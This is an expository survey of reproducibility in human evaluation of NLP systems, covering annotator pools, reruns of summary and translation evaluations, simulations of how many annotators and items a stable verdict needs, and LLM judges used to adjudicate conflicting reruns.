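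An annotator's fluent justification of a choice is poor evidence of a firm preference. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 crowdworkers picked the better of two chatbot responses and then justified the choice on a second page. On 200 occasions, that page secretly showed the response they had rejected. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected text. This does not mean that 91 per cent of choices were arbitrary, because the second page did not show the two responses side by side and annotators had no particular reason to suspect a trick.

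Annotators can also become more alike when they repeat a task. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rated how subjective Estonian texts were and at first agreed only weakly. When they rated a subset again, their scores correlated with each other at 0.678, which was higher than either person's correlation with their own first scores. Part of this is an artefact, since the subset included texts they had disagreed on most, and extreme disagreements tend to shrink on a second attempt. But the two had evidently also come to use the scale more similarly.

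### Four reruns of one summary evaluation

The most deliberate experiment on annotators within ReproHum used the meeting-summary evaluation by Feng and colleagues, whose reruns in Bielefeld and Prague gave very different results. In *ReproHum #0043-4*, Lango, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) carried out the Prague rerun and then three more, each with four annotators and the same ten meetings. They varied the annotators' first language and background, and whether the annotators answered one question about each summary or all four from the original study.

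The transcripts and summaries came to almost 65,000 words, and the team allowed each person eight hours. It paid the new annotators about 115 dollars each, while the original ones had received 10. The team could not find a safe way to check attention, because a question about a meeting would hint at what a good summary should contain. Instead, it rejected anyone who went through the first meeting faster than 400 words a minute.

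| | Original | Prague | Added rerun 1 | Added rerun 2 | Added rerun 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | NLP doctoral students | Doctoral students outside computing | Computer science degree | Computer science degree | Computer science degree |
| First language | Chinese | Neither English nor Chinese | Chinese | English | Chinese |
| Questions per summary | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Human summary | 4.70 | 4.60 | 4.65 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
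| HMNet | 3.52 | 2.68 | 2.23 | 2.90 | 3.08 |
| Best extended PGN | DALL, 3.33 | DKE, 1.93 | DRD, 1.75 | DALL, 2.10 | DRD, 2.53 |
| Worst extended PGN | DTS, 3.05 | DALL and DTS, 1.85 | DTS, 1.60 | DKE, 1.93 | DALL, 2.18 |
| Plain PGN | 2.92 | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.88 |

Human summaries came first every time, HMNet was always the best automatic system, and plain PGN was always the worst, though it tied with one extended version in the first added rerun. The order of the four extended versions of PGN changed across the reruns. Those four versions form six pairs, which gives 24 comparisons over four reruns, and 11 kept the original order, about what chance would produce. Of the 60 comparisons between other pairs, 59 kept the original order.

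The gaps in the middle of the ranking were tiny. Each average comes from 40 ratings, and in the first added rerun the rounded averages correspond to totals of 66 points for DALL and 65 for DKE. If one annotator had rated one DALL summary a point lower, the two would have tied. An order this close can change even if the annotators' first languages have no effect.

Feng and colleagues had claimed that their additions improve a plain PGN. The difference between plain PGN and each extended version was not statistically significant in any of the four reruns, but the extended versions scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other. If all five systems were equally good, plain PGN would finish at the bottom in all four reruns well under 1% of the time. Annotators of several kinds probably did find plain PGN's ten summaries a little worse, and each rerun alone was probably too small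 to establish it. Because every rerun used the same ten meetings, the results are weaker evidence about how PGN would do on other meetings. DALL, which combines all the additions, again showed no advantage, since it was the best extended version in one rerun and the worst, or joint worst, in two.

The largest change was in the scores. Automatic summaries averaged 3.20 in the original evaluation and between 1.74 and 2.40 in the reruns, while human summaries stayed within a tenth of a point of their original average. The new annotators were stricter only with the automatic summaries, which made the gap between the two much wider. HMNet's lead over the best extended PGN also grew, from 0.19 points to between 0.48 and 0.80.

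Lango and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of an NLP background in all four new groups. People who work on summarisers know what weak ones produce and may grade them leniently. This is plausible, but the design cannot confirm it because none of the four reruns included NLP researchers. As far as the design shows, any other difference between the original and the reruns could explain the drop equally well. The new annotators read instructions in English instead of Chinese and answered in an online form instead of a text console. They also took part after ChatGPT had appeared, which the team says may have raised expectations.

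Comparisons among the added reruns are cleaner. The first two differ only in the annotators' first language, and automatic summaries averaged 1.74 with Chinese speakers and 2.13 with English speakers. The first and third differ only in the number of questions, and their averages were 1.74 and 2.40. One annotator in the third rerun barely agreed with the other three, and leaving that person out lowers 2.40 to 2.20. Both gaps are then about 0.4 points. With four people per group, chance could easily produce gaps of that size, and Lango and colleagues found no significant difference between the reruns. They suggest that annotators who answer several questions may spread their criticism across them, and they recommend keeping all the original questions in a rerun. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The experiment lacks a fifth group that matches one of the four exactly,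 which would show how much two groups differ under the same conditions.

The third added rerun also covered the other questions. The ranking resembled the original about as closely on coverage as on informativeness, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.75 when the odd annotator is left out. On conciseness, the correlation was 0.39. HMNet, clearly the least concise system in the original, ranked near the middle in the rerun.

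### Native and fluent speakers

In an earlier study, *A Comparison of Hedged and Non-hedged NLG Texts* (2007), Mahamood and colleagues tested whether readers like machine-written texts to contain hedges, phrases that soften a statement. Native English speakers preferred the texts without hedges, and non-native speakers preferred the texts with them. The study was small, however, and small numbers can easily suggest a difference between pools.

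Mahamood reran the study for ReproGen in 2021 with 11 people, compared with 25 in the original. Of the two groups, native and fluent speakers, one had the same preference as in the original and the other had the opposite. It is unclear which group reversed, because Belz and colleagues list a correlation of −1 for native speakers and +1 for fluent speakers, while Mahamood reports the reverse. Each correlation appears to compare two averages from each run, in which case it can only be +1 or −1. The groups also averaged just five or six people each. The results are equally compatible with a change in native or fluent speakers' preferences and with no change.

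### Professional translators and crowdworkers

Machine translation researchers have run much larger experiments. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Their annotators were bilingual crowdworkers who rated sentences in isolation. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Under that definition, inattentive or unskilled annotators make a finding of parity more likely, because random ratings hide real differences.

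Two teams re-examined the claim within months, using the translations that Microsoft had released. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual NLP researchers to rank a human translation, Microsoft's and Google's. They showed the sentences in order, with the neighbouring sentences visible. On texts originally written in Chinese, both groups ranked the human translation first, Microsoft's second and Google's third. The gap between the human translation and Microsoft's was wide and statistically significant in the professionals' rankings, but narrow and not significant in the researchers', although the researchers had supplied more judgements. Only the researchers' judgements therefore met the 2018 definition of parity.

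The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13. But two professionals are a very small sample. One of them was a native English speaker, while all three researchers were native Chinese speakers, so the groups differed in native language as well as translation training.

Procedure also mattered. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only professionals and varied whether they saw isolated sentences or whole documents. When asked which of two isolated sentences better expressed the meaning of the source, the professionals chose the human version in 86 of the 189 cases where they had a preference, which is not significantly different from half. For whole documents they chose it in 104 of 178, significantly more than half. A machine that translated each sentence separately gave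 the same app three different names in one article, an error that can't be seen in a single sentence. A rerun of the original study with professionals and isolated sentences might therefore have confirmed parity, and readers might have concluded that expertise makes no difference. A later review by some of the same researchers, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), treats the annotators, the context and the quality of the reference translations as separate choices, each of which can affect a claim of parity.

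*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a study at Google, gives the clearest separation between the effect of changing the annotators and the effect of changing the rating method. It used ten sets of translations, including two or three by humans, in each of two language directions. Crowdworkers and six professional translators rated them on the same scale from 0 to 6. A different group of six professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark every error and classify its type and severity. A major error normally carries a penalty of 5 points and a minor one 1 point. Readers can therefore compare crowdworkers with professionals on the same scale, and compare the two methods among professionals. The following results come from counting pairs in the published rankings.

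| Comparison | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers against professionals, same scale | 42 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals against other professionals, different method | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

Two groups of professionals, using different methods, produced almost identical rankings. Crowdworkers came close to the professionals' rankings for German, but for Chinese they matched them on only 60 per cent of pairs. This is strong evidence of a real difference between pools, because the comparison between the two professional groups serves roughly as the missing baseline. The comparison with crowdworkers is not quite even, though, since three professionals rated each segment and only one crowdworker did. The crowdworkers' ten averages for Chinese also lay within 0.28 points of one another, so noise must account for some of the differences in ranking.

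The two pools also rated human translations differently. For German, the best human translation beat the best machine by 0.20 points with crowdworkers and by 1.21 with professionals. For Chinese, crowdworkers gave a machine the top score and ranked one of the two human translations seventh. For a third German version, linguists had paraphrased an existing translation as freely as they could. Professionals placed it above every machine, while crowdworkers put it fifth, behind two machines. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

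These studies' findings about translation quality are now out of date, but the studies changed how evaluations are done. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that by 2026 MQM and a simpler related method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), had become the usual standards at WMT, the yearly conference whose campaigns compare translation systems. In ESA, annotators mark errors without classifying them, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. The 2025 campaign used ESA for 14 language pairs, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026). Its organisers first published an automatic ranking, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), and stated there that the human ranking would replace it. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge all submitted systems except obvious outliers, using a contrastive form of ESA that compares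 translations with one another.

The choice of annotators still matters, even with better annotation forms. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA annotations with those of highly skilled professional translators using a more detailed method. The professionals marked 90 per cent of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, while WMT's annotators had found only 21 per cent of the errors that the professionals marked. A separate round of ESA found 52 per cent of them, so the method alone does not explain WMT's low figure. Because the professionals also marked nearly all the errors WMT's annotators had found, carelessness on their part is unlikely to explain the difference. Their longer list is not necessarily better, though, since a fussy annotator can mark things that no reader would mind.

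### Spotting machine-written text and judging literature

Detecting machine-written text is a useful test of annotators because there is a definite right answer, whereas translation errors leave some room for argument. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed untrained crowdworkers stories, news articles and recipes, some written by people and some by the language model GPT-3. The crowdworkers did no better than chance at telling them apart. Three kinds of short training raised accuracy to 55 per cent at best.

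Four years later, *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested five such people on 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong about one, even though the researchers had a model paraphrase some of its text or try to make it sound human. The texts came from newer models than those in the 2021 study, so the two papers differ in more than their annotators. Within the 2025 study, however, people who seldom used language models did little better than guessing on the same kind of article. Experience with the models made the difference, and a few minutes of training in 2021 had not been enough to replace it. The results from five very accurate people don't show how many frequent users share their skill.

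*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgments of expert and lay readers. Writers with graduate training and several AI models imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and both groups of readers compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them. When the models were only prompted, experts strongly preferred the human writing, and lay readers were divided. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, experts preferred the AI excerpts, especially for their style, and lay readers' preferences also shifted toward the AI excerpts.

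How much experts and lay readers differed thus depended on which model's writing they read. A team that recruited only lay readers would have missed a strong preference among experts when evaluating the prompted models, but both groups had the same overall preference when evaluating the trained ones. Expert panels also don't always favor human writers, although the translation studies might suggest that they do.

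### Crowdworkers who use AI

All these comparisons assume that each pool contains the people its label describes, which has become doubtful for crowdworkers. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that about a third of the participants they surveyed on Prolific, a platform that many reruns use, said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. Answers written with this help were more alike than answers people wrote alone. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that filled in online surveys and passed 99.8 per cent of attention checks.

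Neither study measured how many annotators hand rating tasks over to a model. Westwood showed what an agent can do, not how many annotators use one. Handing over a rating task may be less tempting than handing over a writing task, since clicking a number from 1 to 5 takes less effort than writing a paragraph. The risk is greater for long tasks such as reading meeting transcripts. A reading-speed limit like the one in Prague will not catch an annotator who asks a model for the answers and waits before submitting them.

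Recruiting on the same platform with the same filters no longer guarantees the same pool of annotators for a rerun. If an evaluation from 2020 produces a different result in 2026, some of the new ratings may have come from a language model. Two reruns in 2026 might even agree well with each other because several annotators consulted the same model. High agreement would then be a warning sign, but the usual statistics cannot distinguish it from agreement between people's own judgments.

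### When a different verdict is an error

Agreement statistics cannot show which of two annotator pools is right. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) separates five sources of annotation problems (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity) and argues that each needs a different remedy, although they can all look alike in the ratings.

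Abercrombie and colleagues proposed sorting items by how much annotators agree with each other and how consistently each annotator repeats their own answers. If annotators disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or the work careless. To test this, two experts labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels did not match the agreement figures, and the experts agreed little with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47. The idea may still be right, but nobody can yet use it to classify individual items. It also would not detect an annotator who misreads an item the same way each time.

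It is better to judge whether a pool of annotators is wrong by what the rating is supposed to measure. If the question has an answer that does not depend on who is asked, a pool that gives a different answer is wrong, however large and consistent it is. The crowdworkers of 2021 who could not recognise GPT-3's writing were wrong about who wrote the texts, and raters who miss a change of meaning in a translation are wrong too. For translation errors, it makes sense to trust professionals over crowdworkers, chiefly because professionals mark the errors they find and other people can check them.

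When a study asks how a text strikes its readers, two groups of annotators can disagree and both be right. Lay readers are the authority on whether they enjoyed a machine's story, but they cannot overrule experts on whether its prose resembles a particular author's. The error is usually in the write-up, when a paper reports that one system "is better" without saying for whom. The same caution applies to demographic differences in safety ratings.

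Even an accurately reported difference between groups of annotators should appear again in a second sample from each population before anyone calls it a difference between the populations. Google's two groups of professional translators come close to meeting that standard, but Mahamood's 11 readers do not.

Many criteria fall between these cases. Feng and colleagues' annotators judged whether a summary contained the key information from a meeting. Whether a decision appears in the summary is a matter of fact, but whether it was key depends partly on what the reader needs. NLP students who gave an automatic summary 3 out of 5 may have overlooked omissions that others noticed, or they may have meant that it was fair for a machine. Having a second group of NLP doctoral students and a group from outside the field rate the same ten meetings would show whether the generous scores are typical of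 the field or only of the four people who took part.

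## How many annotators and items a stable verdict needs

Rerunning every evaluation with new people would cost too much, so some researchers simulate reruns instead. They start with a dataset in which many people rated each item. They randomly draw some of the items and a few of the annotators, treat those ratings as a complete study, and record which system wins. After a thousand draws, the share in which the better system wins shows how reliable a study of that size is.

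If K annotators rate each of N items, the team pays for N × K ratings. A budget of 1,000 ratings could cover 1,000 items with one rating each, or 20 items with 50 ratings each.

### Two systems with a known winner

Counting correct verdicts requires knowing which system is better. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, built a simulator in which the better system is known in advance. Annotators label items, for example by how toxic a comment is, and two systems predict the labels. System A's answers come from the same distribution as the annotators' labels, so it does as well as another group of people would. System B's answers contain added errors, so any verdict that B is better is wrong.

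In the ReproHum experiments, by contrast, annotators rated texts the systems had written. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) explains how to adapt the method to that case, but its experiments also compare predicted labels with annotators' labels.

These studies mostly report p-values. To get one, the simulator mixes A's and B's answers at random, which makes the two systems equally good, and counts how often they still show a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a difference is significant if this happens less than 5 per cent of the time. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.

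Wein and colleagues simulated 1,000 items with five responses each. Because they could generate unlimited data, they knew the true p-value and could check estimates from a single dataset against it. When the systems differed slightly, resampling the items and keeping all five responses gave an estimate within 0.002 of the true value under the best metric. Keeping only the first response to each item gave estimates that were off by at least 0.06, an error large enough to change whether a result counts as significant.

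### Tracking annotators across items

These simulators generate each item's ratings independently. Real annotators rate many items and bring the same habits to all of them. If 40 people each rate 125 conversations, they produce 5,000 ratings but apply only 40 people's standards. Someone who is slow to call anything unsafe affects the results for all 125 conversations they rate.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, therefore resample whole annotators from real data. Their method is a multi-level bootstrap. A bootstrap draws from a dataset with replacement, so some entries appear several times and others not at all, and this one draws both items and people. On DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people rated for safety, it works as follows:

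1. Draw N conversations.
2. Draw K annotators and take their ratings of all those conversations as the reference labels.
3. Keep the conversations, draw K annotators again, and use their ratings as system A's answers.
4. Create system B's answers in the same way, then change a fixed share of them at random. In the main results the share is 30 per cent.
5. Score both systems against the reference labels and record the difference.
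6. Repeat this 1,000 times, do the same with A's and B's answers mixed together, and calculate the p-value.

For comparison, the team also ran a version that draws new annotators for each conversation, which treats all 5,000 ratings as unrelated even when they came from the same person. The second dataset, of toxic comments on social media, needed a different procedure because the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. For this dataset, the tracked version draws batches first, then comments and annotators within each batch.

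The table compares the two versions on two metrics. Accuracy is the share of items on which a system's most common answer matches the annotators' most common label. Mean absolute error measures how far the system's mix of answers is from the annotators' mix of labels.

| Data and metric | Annotators not tracked | Annotators tracked |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy, 5,000 ratings | p = 0.019 | p = 0.045 |
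| DICES, mean absolute error, 1,000 ratings | p = 0.020 | p = 0.032 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings needed | 2,500 ratings needed |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 ratings needed | 1,000 ratings needed |

On DICES, the difference in accuracy between the systems is significant whether or not the analysis tracks which annotator gave each rating, but ignoring this makes the p-value less than half what it should be. When the noise is 20 per cent, which brings the systems closer together, the difference becomes significant at 25,000 ratings if the analysis ignores annotators, but not at any budget tested, up to 50,000 ratings, if it tracks them.

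The number of annotators can explain the toxicity result. At one rating per comment, with each annotator rating a batch of 20, 500 ratings come from about 25 annotators and 2,500 come from about 125. The fivefold increase is approximate because the team tested only budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 ratings. The true factor could be anywhere from two to ten.

### More annotators per item, or more items

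Homan and colleagues found that even five to ten responses per item are often too few. With 1,000 items and mean absolute error as the metric, they needed at least 25 annotators per item, or 25,000 ratings. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) then used simulated labels, modelled on five real datasets, to search for the smallest total number of ratings that would reveal the better system. The table gives that total for two metrics, with the number of annotators per item (K) that produced the lowest p-value.

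| Data | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, K = 1 | 1,000 ratings, K = 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, K = 1 | 500 ratings, K = 80 |
| Offensive texts, annotators from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, K = 2 | 1,000 ratings, K = 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 labels | 250 ratings, K = 1 | 250 ratings, K = 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 labels | 500 ratings, K = 100 | 250 ratings, K = 240 |

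Total variation adds up the absolute differences between the system's and the annotators' shares for each label. Suppose six in ten annotators call a comment toxic, and a system answers "toxic" nine times in ten. The system's accuracy on that comment is perfect because its most frequent answer matches the annotators' majority label, but its total variation is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Measuring that gap requires a good estimate of the annotators' shares, and a handful of annotators is too few to distinguish 60 per cent from 80.

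When the metric is accuracy, extra annotators mostly confirm a majority that was already clear. Adding them can even hide the difference between the systems, because in these simulations each system also gives K answers per item. When K is large, the majority of B's answers is usually right despite its errors. With 2,500 simulated toxicity ratings, the better system had the higher accuracy in 86 per cent of runs at K = 1, 65 per cent at K = 10 and 41 per cent at K = 100. At K = 100 there are only 25 comments and the two systems often tie, so the 41 per cent does not mean that the worse system usually won.

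When a metric counts wins item by item, adding items can also help more than adding annotators. If system A's error on an item is 0.10 and system B's is 0.12, a new panel might change A's error to 0.11, but A still wins that item. Homan and colleagues use this example to explain why extra items helped more than extra annotators with this metric in their simulations.

Based on these results, two of the researchers advise in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) that teams that want to capture the range of opinion often need more than ten annotators per item, while teams that only want the majority label should usually add items. One annotator per item was best for accuracy on three of the five sets of labels above, and on the toxicity data in the multi-level bootstrap, even with annotators tracked. But on DICES, the bootstrap gave its best accuracy result with 40 annotators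 per item and needed five times the budget in *Forest vs Tree*. The case for a single annotator is therefore weaker for safety ratings, on which people often disagree.

The case for very large K also depends on the simulation's noise affecting B's answers on every item. That is why a single tweet is enough in the last row of the table, which has 250 ratings at 240 per item. Real systems do well on some inputs and badly on others, and finding those differences takes many items, so nobody should choose between two systems on the basis of one tweet. The team did not test other kinds of noise or check its results on newly collected ratings. The small budgets also depend on B being much worse than A, since B's answers come from a mixture that is 30 per cent noise.

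### Giving every system the same annotators

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied evaluations closer to those in the reruns, because people judged the systems' own outputs. They used translations of 181 documents by 15 systems into German and 13 into Chinese, counting a human translation in each language as a system. For each document, three professional translators used the MQM method to mark the errors in every translation. The team then simulated smaller studies from subsets of these ratings.

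To compare designs, they defined *stable ranking probability* over all ordered pairs of simulated studies with the same design. It is the share of pairs in which every significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there.

This measure is strict, since one reversal among the 105 pairs of German systems makes the whole comparison fail. It is fairer than pairwise rank agreement (P) in one respect, because two nearly equal systems can swap places without penalty. But a study that finds no significant differences automatically counts as stable, so the measure gives a design no credit for detecting differences.

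How translations were assigned to annotators mattered most. For German, stability was about twice as high when the same annotator rated every system's translation of a document as it was with random assignment. Random assignment can give a harsh annotator more outputs from one system than from another. Giving each annotator equal numbers of outputs from every system, but from different documents, removed part of this problem. The results were still generally less stable than when one annotator rated all the translations of a document, because an annotator may be especially strict about one kind of text.

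Matching annotators in this way requires no extra ratings, and translation researchers have adopted it, for example in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025). Where assignment was random, rescaling each annotator's scores to the same average and spread also helped. Equal workloads improved stability for German but reduced it for Chinese.

With the number of ratings fixed, one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings for half as many documents, in both languages. The study that advised using more than ten annotators measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The rankings were based on each system's average score across documents, and a new document adds information about both the system and the annotator. The team also compared only one rating per document with two, and its annotators were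 experienced professionals.

The absolute stability estimates are probably too high. Each document had only three ratings to draw from, so two simulated studies of the same documents share about a third of their ratings, while real reruns share none.

### A narrow gap, worked through

A study can have one rating per item and still use many annotators. The total number of annotators matters separately from K, because annotators differ in which system they prefer as well as in how strict they are. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three Bangla speakers each rate all the emoji summaries that eight language models produced for 290 sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5. A standard test, which treats only the sentences as a random sample, found significant differences in 19 of 28 pairs of systems. A test that also treated the annotators as a sample from a larger population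 found none. When each annotator was left out in turn, the winner changed in two of the three cases.

Their figures make it possible to calculate how often a verdict would reverse. Suppose the whole population of annotators would put one system 0.1 points ahead of another on these 290 sentences. Each annotator rates both systems, so strictness cancels out, but a personal preference for one system does not. The study's variance figure for such preferences, which also includes ordinary rating noise, is 20.25. The gap that a single annotator reports therefore varies around the true gap with a standard deviation of √(2 × 20.25 / 290), or about 0.37 points. With n annotators, the chance of a reversed verdict is

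Φ(−0.1 × √n / 0.37)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The table also shows a wider gap of 0.3 points, and the chance that two separate panels of the same size would disagree about the narrow one.

| Annotators | Reversed, gap of 0.3 | Reversed, gap of 0.1 | Two panels disagree, gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 39% | 48% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 20% | 32% |
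| 30 | under 0.1% | 7% | 13% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

With three annotators and a narrow gap, a rerun is only slightly more informative than a coin toss. Adding sentences would barely help, because the annotators' personal preferences would remain. With ten times as many sentences, three annotators would still reverse the verdict 32 per cent of the time. Without such preferences, three annotators would get it wrong only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Sadab and Sakhawat similarly conclude that the full ranking would need 27 annotators to be reliable by the usual standard, and that with three, no number of sentences would be enough.

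A team can reduce the risk of a reversal without buying more ratings. Three people who each rate all 290 sentences give 870 ratings per system. Thirty people who each rate 29 sentences also give 870, still with three ratings per sentence. The larger group cuts the chance of a reversal from 32 per cent to about 10, as long as each person rates both systems on the same sentences. Recruiting and training 30 people costs more, but this option deserves consideration alongside the choice between N and K.

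Emoji summaries are an extreme case, since the three annotators' rankings of the systems had almost nothing in common. People probably differ less over which system writes more grammatically. The percentages are also only illustrative, because the estimate of how much preferences vary comes from three people.

### Closely matched systems

In the table, a gap of 0.1 needs 27 annotators to be as safe from reversal as a gap of 0.3 with three. Dividing the gap by three multiplies the required panel by nine. The same rule applies when annotators simply choose the better of two outputs. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of judgements needed to detect a difference 90 per cent of the time as

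n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

where δ is the distance between the better system's win rate and 50 per cent. A win rate of 60 per cent requires about 263 judgements, 56 per cent about 731, and 55 per cent about 1,052.

These numbers assume independent judgements. In the audit of recent papers described earlier, evaluations typically had three annotators and 170 outputs. Even if all 510 judgements were independent, they would be enough to reliably detect only win rates of about 57 per cent or more. The real limit is higher because the same three people supply all the judgements.

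Narrow margins are common. Lee looked at pairs of models with at least 200 clear preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous replies from two chatbots. In 17.6 per cent of these pairs, the better model won no more than 60 per cent of the time. On a similar site for code, the share was 41 per cent. An evaluation that finds no significant difference may therefore have been too small to detect one, so the result is not evidence that the systems are equally good.

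Developers often face even closer comparisons, such as two versions of one model with different training. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) tested how well automatic evaluators match Chatbot Arena's human rankings in such cases. For one widely used LLM judge, a version of AlpacaEval, Kendall's τ was 0.87 over all models but 0.20 for pairs that the judge scored less than two points apart. Papers that use this judge report improvements of about that size. Ignoring ties, these values mean that the judge agreed with the human ranking on about 93 per cent of all pairs but only 60 per cent of the close ones.

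This test concerns LLM judges, and some of the disagreement may come from noise in the human rankings, which are also least certain for close pairs. It still shows that an evaluation can look reliable because it includes many easy comparisons. Human panels face the same problem as systems become closer in quality.

### What resampling leaves out

Every method in this section draws from people who have already given ratings. Resampling can therefore estimate how much the results depend on who happened to take part, but not how much a second pool would differ, because the data include no one from that pool. Homan and colleagues likewise say that their test measures sampling error but not sampling bias.

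In Google's translation study, professionals and crowdworkers ranked the same Chinese-to-English translations quite differently. With enough crowdworkers, resampling could have shown their ranking to be almost perfectly stable without revealing this disagreement.

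## Language models as a tiebreaker between conflicting reruns

When two reruns of an experiment disagree, the ratings alone cannot show which is closer to the truth. In the reruns of Puduppully and Lapata's study of basketball reports, annotators in Chicago ranked the template system last on every criterion, while annotators in Tilburg ranked it first. In 2025, two researchers in Dublin proposed using language models to break such ties.

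The idea came from an experiment with a different purpose. *Ask Me Like I'm Human* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) tested whether models could replace human annotators when given the same instructions word for word. On short texts generated from data, the average of three models correlated with the average human score at 0.93 to 0.97 for criteria about content, and at 0.76 to 0.78 for fluency and text structure. Single annotators correlated with it at only 0.68 or 0.69. On the basketball reports, the models' results agreed with those from Chicago but not with those from Tilburg.

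### How the check works

Belz and colleagues turned this into a standard procedure, which they call a sanity check, for the 2025 ReproNLP report. They use as many models as the original study had annotators per item. Each model gets the original instructions with minimal changes, such as leaving out the consent form, plus a description of the rating scale and the answer format. A script extracts the answers. If it cannot read some of them, they look at a tenth of each model's outputs and write extra rules. They replace any answer that is still unreadable with a random one, then combine the ratings as the original team did.

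A second paper, *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (2025), sets conditions for trusting the outcome. Several different models, or groups of models, must agree strongly with each other and with one of the human evaluations, and disagree strongly with the other. Belz and colleagues reason that if the original, one rerun and all the models agree, they are more likely to be right than the one evaluation that differs. They add that the differing rerun need not be faulty, because its annotators may have been a statistical outlier.

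### Five conflicts from the earlier rounds

Huidrom and Belz tested the idea on five experiments from three papers, each with one rerun that supported the original and one that did not. They formed 12 groups from eight open models with 7 to 104 billion parameters. The table gives the range of Pearson correlations between the groups' system scores and those from each human evaluation.

| Experiment | Original | Supporting rerun | Dissenting rerun |
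|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues, coverage | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.87 to 0.98 | −0.66 to 0.01 |
| Feng and colleagues, informativeness | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.94 to 0.98 | −0.15 to 0.06 |
| Puduppully and Lapata, coherence | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 | −0.63 to −0.55 |
| Puduppully and Lapata, conciseness | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.94 | −0.62 to −0.48 |
| Puduppully and Lapata, grammaticality | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.13 to 0.36 |

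The models' judgments support the original results every time, though less clearly on grammaticality, where one of the two groups did not rank the template last.

Huidrom and Belz also use how the results disagree to guess what happened in the outlying reruns. They argue that an unusual sample of annotators should not produce correlations near zero with every other evaluation, so a coding error may have mixed up the scores in the Bielefeld rerun of Feng and colleagues' study. They suggest that somebody accidentally reversed the sign of the Tilburg scores for coherence and conciseness, where the correlations are clearly negative.

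A reversed sign does not explain the published scores well. On those two criteria, 10 of the 20 pairs of systems kept their original order in Tilburg. Reversing all the Tilburg scores would restore the original order of the eight pairs that involve the template but upset nearly all the others, so 9 of the 20 pairs would match the original order.

### Three conflicts from 2025

Belz and colleagues applied the check to three more experiments. For every two evaluations, the table shows how many pairs of systems came out in the same order.

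| Experiment | Original and rerun | Models and original | Models and rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| August and colleagues, errors both annotators found | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| August and colleagues, errors either annotator found | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gu and colleagues, Dublin rerun | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Gu and colleagues, Bielefeld rerun | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Reif and colleagues | 6 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

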